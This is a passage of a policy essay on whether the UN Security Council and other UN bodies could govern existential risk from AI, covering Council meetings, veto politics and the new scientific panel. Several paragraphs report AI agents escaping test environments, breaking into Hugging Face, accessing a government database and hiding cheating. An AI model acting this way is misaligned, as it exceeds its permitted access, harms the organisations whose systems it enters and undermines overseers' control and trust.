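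The criticism is fair of anyone who claims to have surveyed the whole system. But Rhodes and Kemp mapped which dangers the existing rules and organisations covered, while Nindler asked what the UN could do about those dangers. Rhodes and Kemp's section on UN governance has only one sentence on the Security Council's mandate and doesn't discuss whether the Council could treat AI as a threat to the peace.

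Rhodes and Kemp's map helps explain why Nindler wanted something new. They called the development of highly capable AI the most neglected part of international AI law. Voluntary work by companies and groups of experts had only partly filled the gap. They cite a 2017 survey of 45 projects to build such AI, which found that only 15 were directly involved in safety research. The UN's telecommunications agency held yearly AI summits, but it could regulate only telecommunications.

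Although the book version of their report is from 2024, all of this describes 2019, when the report first appeared. Governments have done a good deal since then, but *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* still finds global mechanisms insufficient for the major risks in 2026, partly because few governments take part in joint international assessments of the most advanced systems.

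### How much attention had the UN paid?

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential risks to humanity should concern international policymakers*, searched the UN's digital library for discussions of existential risk. Of the 97 mentions they found, 67 (69%) were about nuclear war. Only 30 were about anything else, including AI, engineered organisms, supervolcanoes and existential risk as a general category. Boyd and Wilson concluded that the UN was paying too little attention to these dangers, and urged member states to press for action on them.

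These figures justify caution about what the UN can do, but they don't show that it is incapable. They are counts of mentions, and an organisation can discuss a danger for decades without removing it, as the UN has with nuclear war, or have powers it has never used. When Nindler wrote, the UN had so little experience with existential risk from AI that a claim about its capability had to rest mostly on its legal powers and on comparisons with other dangers. The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI, so the count is also a poor guide to how much attention it gives the subject today.

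Boyd and Wilson mention asteroids as a danger that the UN already tries to reduce, and Rhodes and Kemp explain how. A UN committee on outer space, which had 92 member states when they wrote, is central to the work, but experts at national space agencies do most of it. These experts track objects near the Earth, share their data and study how to deflect one. Rhodes and Kemp think this works fairly well for detection and prevention, though there is less planning for an impact. The UN can therefore help manage at least one existential risk without inspectors or the threat of force. But asteroids are a much easier case than AI, because no government or company gains anything by letting one hit the Earth.

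## Have UN bodies used their powers on AI?

UN bodies have used their powers to discuss AI, study it and make recommendations, but not their power to give orders. The Security Council's members have met about AI at least eight times since July 2023, counting informal sessions. The Council doesn't appear to have adopted any resolution on AI, or to have found under Article 39 that AI is a threat to the peace. The General Assembly has created a scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments, but neither can bind anyone.

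### The Council's meetings up to September 2026

The Council's meetings on AI all seem to have ended after members and their guests spoke, without a resolution or a presidential statement. Council meetings often end this way. The Council normally makes binding decisions through resolutions, while a presidential statement needs the agreement of all fifteen members and usually creates no duties.

Britain held the Security Council's first formal meeting about AI on 18 July 2023, and the United States held the second on 19 December 2024, according to the *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) by Security Council Report, an independent group that monitors the Council. The 2023 briefing covered the benefits and dangers of AI in general. Russia's representative questioned whether anyone knew enough about the risks to treat AI as a source of threats to global stability, which is close to the question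 the Council would face under Article 39. At the 2024 briefing, chaired by US Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Secretary-General António Guterres focused more on AI in warfare.

Some members also organised "Arria-formula" meetings, which are not official Council meetings and so cannot produce a Council decision. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held one in December 2023 on hate speech and disinformation. Another, on 4 April 2025, was about using safe and trustworthy AI to maintain peace.

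On 24 September 2025 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired an open debate of the Security Council, in which states outside the Council could also speak. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed Guterres and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi, as the expected briefers. The United Nations reported that Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, predicted a flood of "super-powerful AI" and called for resilience. The United States, represented by the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any effort by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

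Three months later, four Council members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement on AI and international security. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* welcomes it, but a statement from the Council itself would have required the other eleven members to agree.

On 2 September 2026 the Council held an informal interactive dialogue, another format that produces no formal decision, on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. Nine days later it was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) describes reportedly tense talks over the statement's new language on technology. The Council thus had difficulty agreeing on language about technology even for terrorism, the subject on which it has legislated most boldly.

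The Center on International Cooperation at New York University assessed this record in September 2026 and called the Council aware of AI but "unwired" to deal with it. The Council has no regular access to technical experts on AI, and it struggles to establish who is responsible when private companies and opaque software are involved. The Center thinks that the Council could adapt its existing mechanisms, for example by holding recurring briefings, but that the permanent members lack the consensus to create a dedicated AI body.

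The Center's assessment is mainly about AI in armed conflict, so it doesn't settle what the Council could do about extinction. The permanent members might find it harder to agree on action against extinction, because they disagree about whether the danger is real. But they might also find it easier, because an AI that nobody controls would be no use to any of them, whereas the Center expects them to resist rules on military AI because they are developing it themselves.

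The Center is more hopeful about the speeches. It argues that when states keep endorsing ideas such as "meaningful human control", they contribute to customary international law, which can bind states without a treaty. This could happen, but it would be slow, and a state that objects consistently while a rule is forming can usually avoid being bound by it. The United States has been objecting since at least 2025.

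### The meeting of 23 September 2026

The Security Council came closest to addressing existential risk from AI on 23 September 2026, when France convened a ministerial briefing during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

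In July, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. By the time the Security Council met, Anthropic had also disclosed four cases in which its models reached other organisations' real systems during tests. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

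These incidents weaken the objection that the danger is purely hypothetical, though none was the permanent loss of control that could end in extinction. As Resolution 1540 showed, the Council does not need to wait for a catastrophe before it acts. A government that doubted in 2023 that AI agents would ever evade their developers' restrictions would have found that position harder to maintain in September 2026, though it could still doubt that such incidents lead to anything much worse.

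Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. By Stanciuc's account, he admitted that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had validated the evidence. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them, saying "The race is not a law of nature," and called for licensing of the most advanced AI.

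BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Bengio describing an "unprecedented threat" that no member of the Council could contain alone. The Charter also uses the word "threat", but a guest's use of it has no legal effect.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole if managed poorly. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that both wanted countries to set safeguards through the Council. Altman argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

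According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, Amodei made more specific requests: agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to evaluate and verify what models can do, and international reporting of serious safety incidents. Much of this resembles the work Nindler wanted from a treaty and an agency. Amodei's list does not include force, which was Nindler's last resort, and states could do everything on it by agreement, without a Chapter VII resolution.

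France, which chaired the meeting, made the legal case for the Council's involvement by arguing that AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise that they could use for harm. This argument is sensible because it ties AI to weapons the Council already deals with, but it covers misuse better than loss of control, which was supposed to be the meeting's new subject. Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot also wanted states to write rules together within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI.

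Britain agreed about the danger. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said the companies were right to admit that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. But he looked to the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027, for a single set of global standards. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, but it cannot bind them.

The United States again took the opposite view. Kratsios said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a new global structure, and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He wanted governments to build their own expertise and cooperate only by sharing best practices.

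China's position was more mixed. Ambassador Fu Cong called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. He also said every country should be free to choose its AI technology, warned against exclusive technology blocs and promoted open-source models. Nindler's agency would struggle to control open models, which anyone can download.

Russia accepted that humans must keep control of AI but wanted each state to decide its own controls. Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for the news agency Xinhua, add that Russia wanted any dialogue to be inclusive, between governments and based on consensus. A consensus rule would give every participant a veto, whereas only five members of the Council have one.

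Two permanent members wanted common international rules, and the United States opposed them. Russia preferred national controls, and China supported cooperation without clearly supporting an authority that could overrule China. The meeting was a briefing and seems to have produced no agreed text. The next day Donald Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House, with AI on the agenda. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, which suggests the two countries find it easier to cooperate on AI directly than through the Council.

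### What the veto does to Nindler's plan

A permanent member of the Security Council could veto the last part of Nindler's plan, where the Council authorises force, and any sanctions that come before it, but states could still sign an AI treaty and create an agency. Suppose 120 states joined the treaty and the agency found that an American company had trained a model without the required tests. The agency could publish its finding, and members could restrict their own trade with the company. But if they asked the Council to order every state to do the same, the United States could veto the order, as China could for a Chinese company.

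The threat of a veto can also stop a resolution before it reaches a vote. Diplomats rarely spend months on a draft that a permanent member has promised to defeat, so a lack of vetoes on AI doesn't mean that the permanent members agree. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* notes that, according to critics, increasing use of the veto has paralysed the Council over the wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine.

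American opposition also threatens the earlier parts of the plan. A government that objects to global governance of AI is unlikely to join the treaty or accept foreign inspectors in its companies' data centres. The agency would then have no right to inspect many of the most important sites, whatever the Council decided.

Governments can change their positions or vote differently from what their speeches suggest, and a permanent member that dislikes a draft can abstain and let it pass. The United States objects to global control of AI, but may not object to every rule that mentions AI. In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, with AI helping to verify it. A resolution against using AI to make such weapons might therefore have a chance, since it would also meet one of Amodei's requests and fit France's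 legal argument. It would do little about an AI system that escaped control accidentally.

Even a mild resolution can easily fail in the Council, as one on climate change did. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a draft that would have made the security effects of climate change a regular part of the Council's work on preventing conflict. It asked the Secretary-General for a report and would not have required any state to cut its emissions. The draft had 113 co-sponsors, well over half of the UN's members, and twelve of the Council's fifteen members voted for it. India voted against it, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it.

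Russia argued that the draft would turn a scientific and economic problem into a political one. India said that climate change belonged in the UN's climate negotiations, where every country takes part. Countries could raise both objections again over AI. In 2023, Russia doubted that the risks of AI were well enough understood, and scientists agree far less about extinction from AI than about global warming.

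The objection about the proper forum is weaker for AI, because AI has no equivalent of the climate treaties. But reluctant states could argue that the subject belongs with the General Assembly's new bodies. The twelve votes for the climate draft also suggest that winning a majority may not be the main difficulty, since one permanent member could veto an AI resolution that almost all the rest of the Council supported.

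Even so, the Council's members have kept looking for ways to work on AI informally. A new group of experts on technology and security held its first meeting on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues. It might give members some of the technical advice that the Center on International Cooperation found lacking. But members set up a similar informal group on climate in 2020, and the draft resolution still failed a year later.

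### What the rest of the UN has done

On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. BISI's *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA* points out that the resolution is not binding.

The panel has 40 members, who serve as individual experts rather than as representatives of their governments. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against the appointments but could not block them.

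The panel's job is to assess evidence about the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. Its yearly report must be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. It issued a preliminary report in July 2026. By the time the Assembly opened its new session in September, the panel had also published a brief on how the OpenAI agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board and attacked Hugging Face.

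States disagree about how dangerous AI is, which is one of the main obstacles to Security Council action. The UN panel could help, because a government may find it harder to dismiss a warning from the panel than one from a company or a rival. But unlike the IAEA, the panel has no power to inspect sites or report violations to the Council, so it has to rely on evidence that others publish or choose to share.

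The Global Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and other groups. The Assembly planned the Dialogue's first full meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. The co-chairs summarise the discussion, but their summary is not binding. The Dialogue gives every country a chance to speak about a technology that a few countries dominate. Governments could also use it to find out whether they agree on enough to start negotiating a treaty, which would bind them only once they had ratified it.

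AI came up in 128 of 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier, the Center on International Cooperation reports. But this growing interest has not been enough to produce a treaty even on a narrower subject. In November 2026, about 100 countries tried and failed in Geneva to start negotiations on a binding agreement about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Guterres had asked governments in 2023 to conclude such an agreement by 2026.

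On 23 November 2026 Guterres also made a much broader request, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Al Jazeera reported that month. He raised the subject again the next day at a Security Council open debate on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted common baselines for the most advanced systems, common methods of evaluating and verifying their risks, and independent oversight.

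Guterres told the Council that it had a "special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace. But he relied mainly on the panel and the Global Dialogue for his framework, and he does not seem to have asked the Council for a finding under Article 39. That was probably realistic, given what Kratsios had told the Council two months earlier, but it means the framework depends on the consent of the states it is meant to restrain. Guterres cannot impose his deadline on them, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press governments to meet it.
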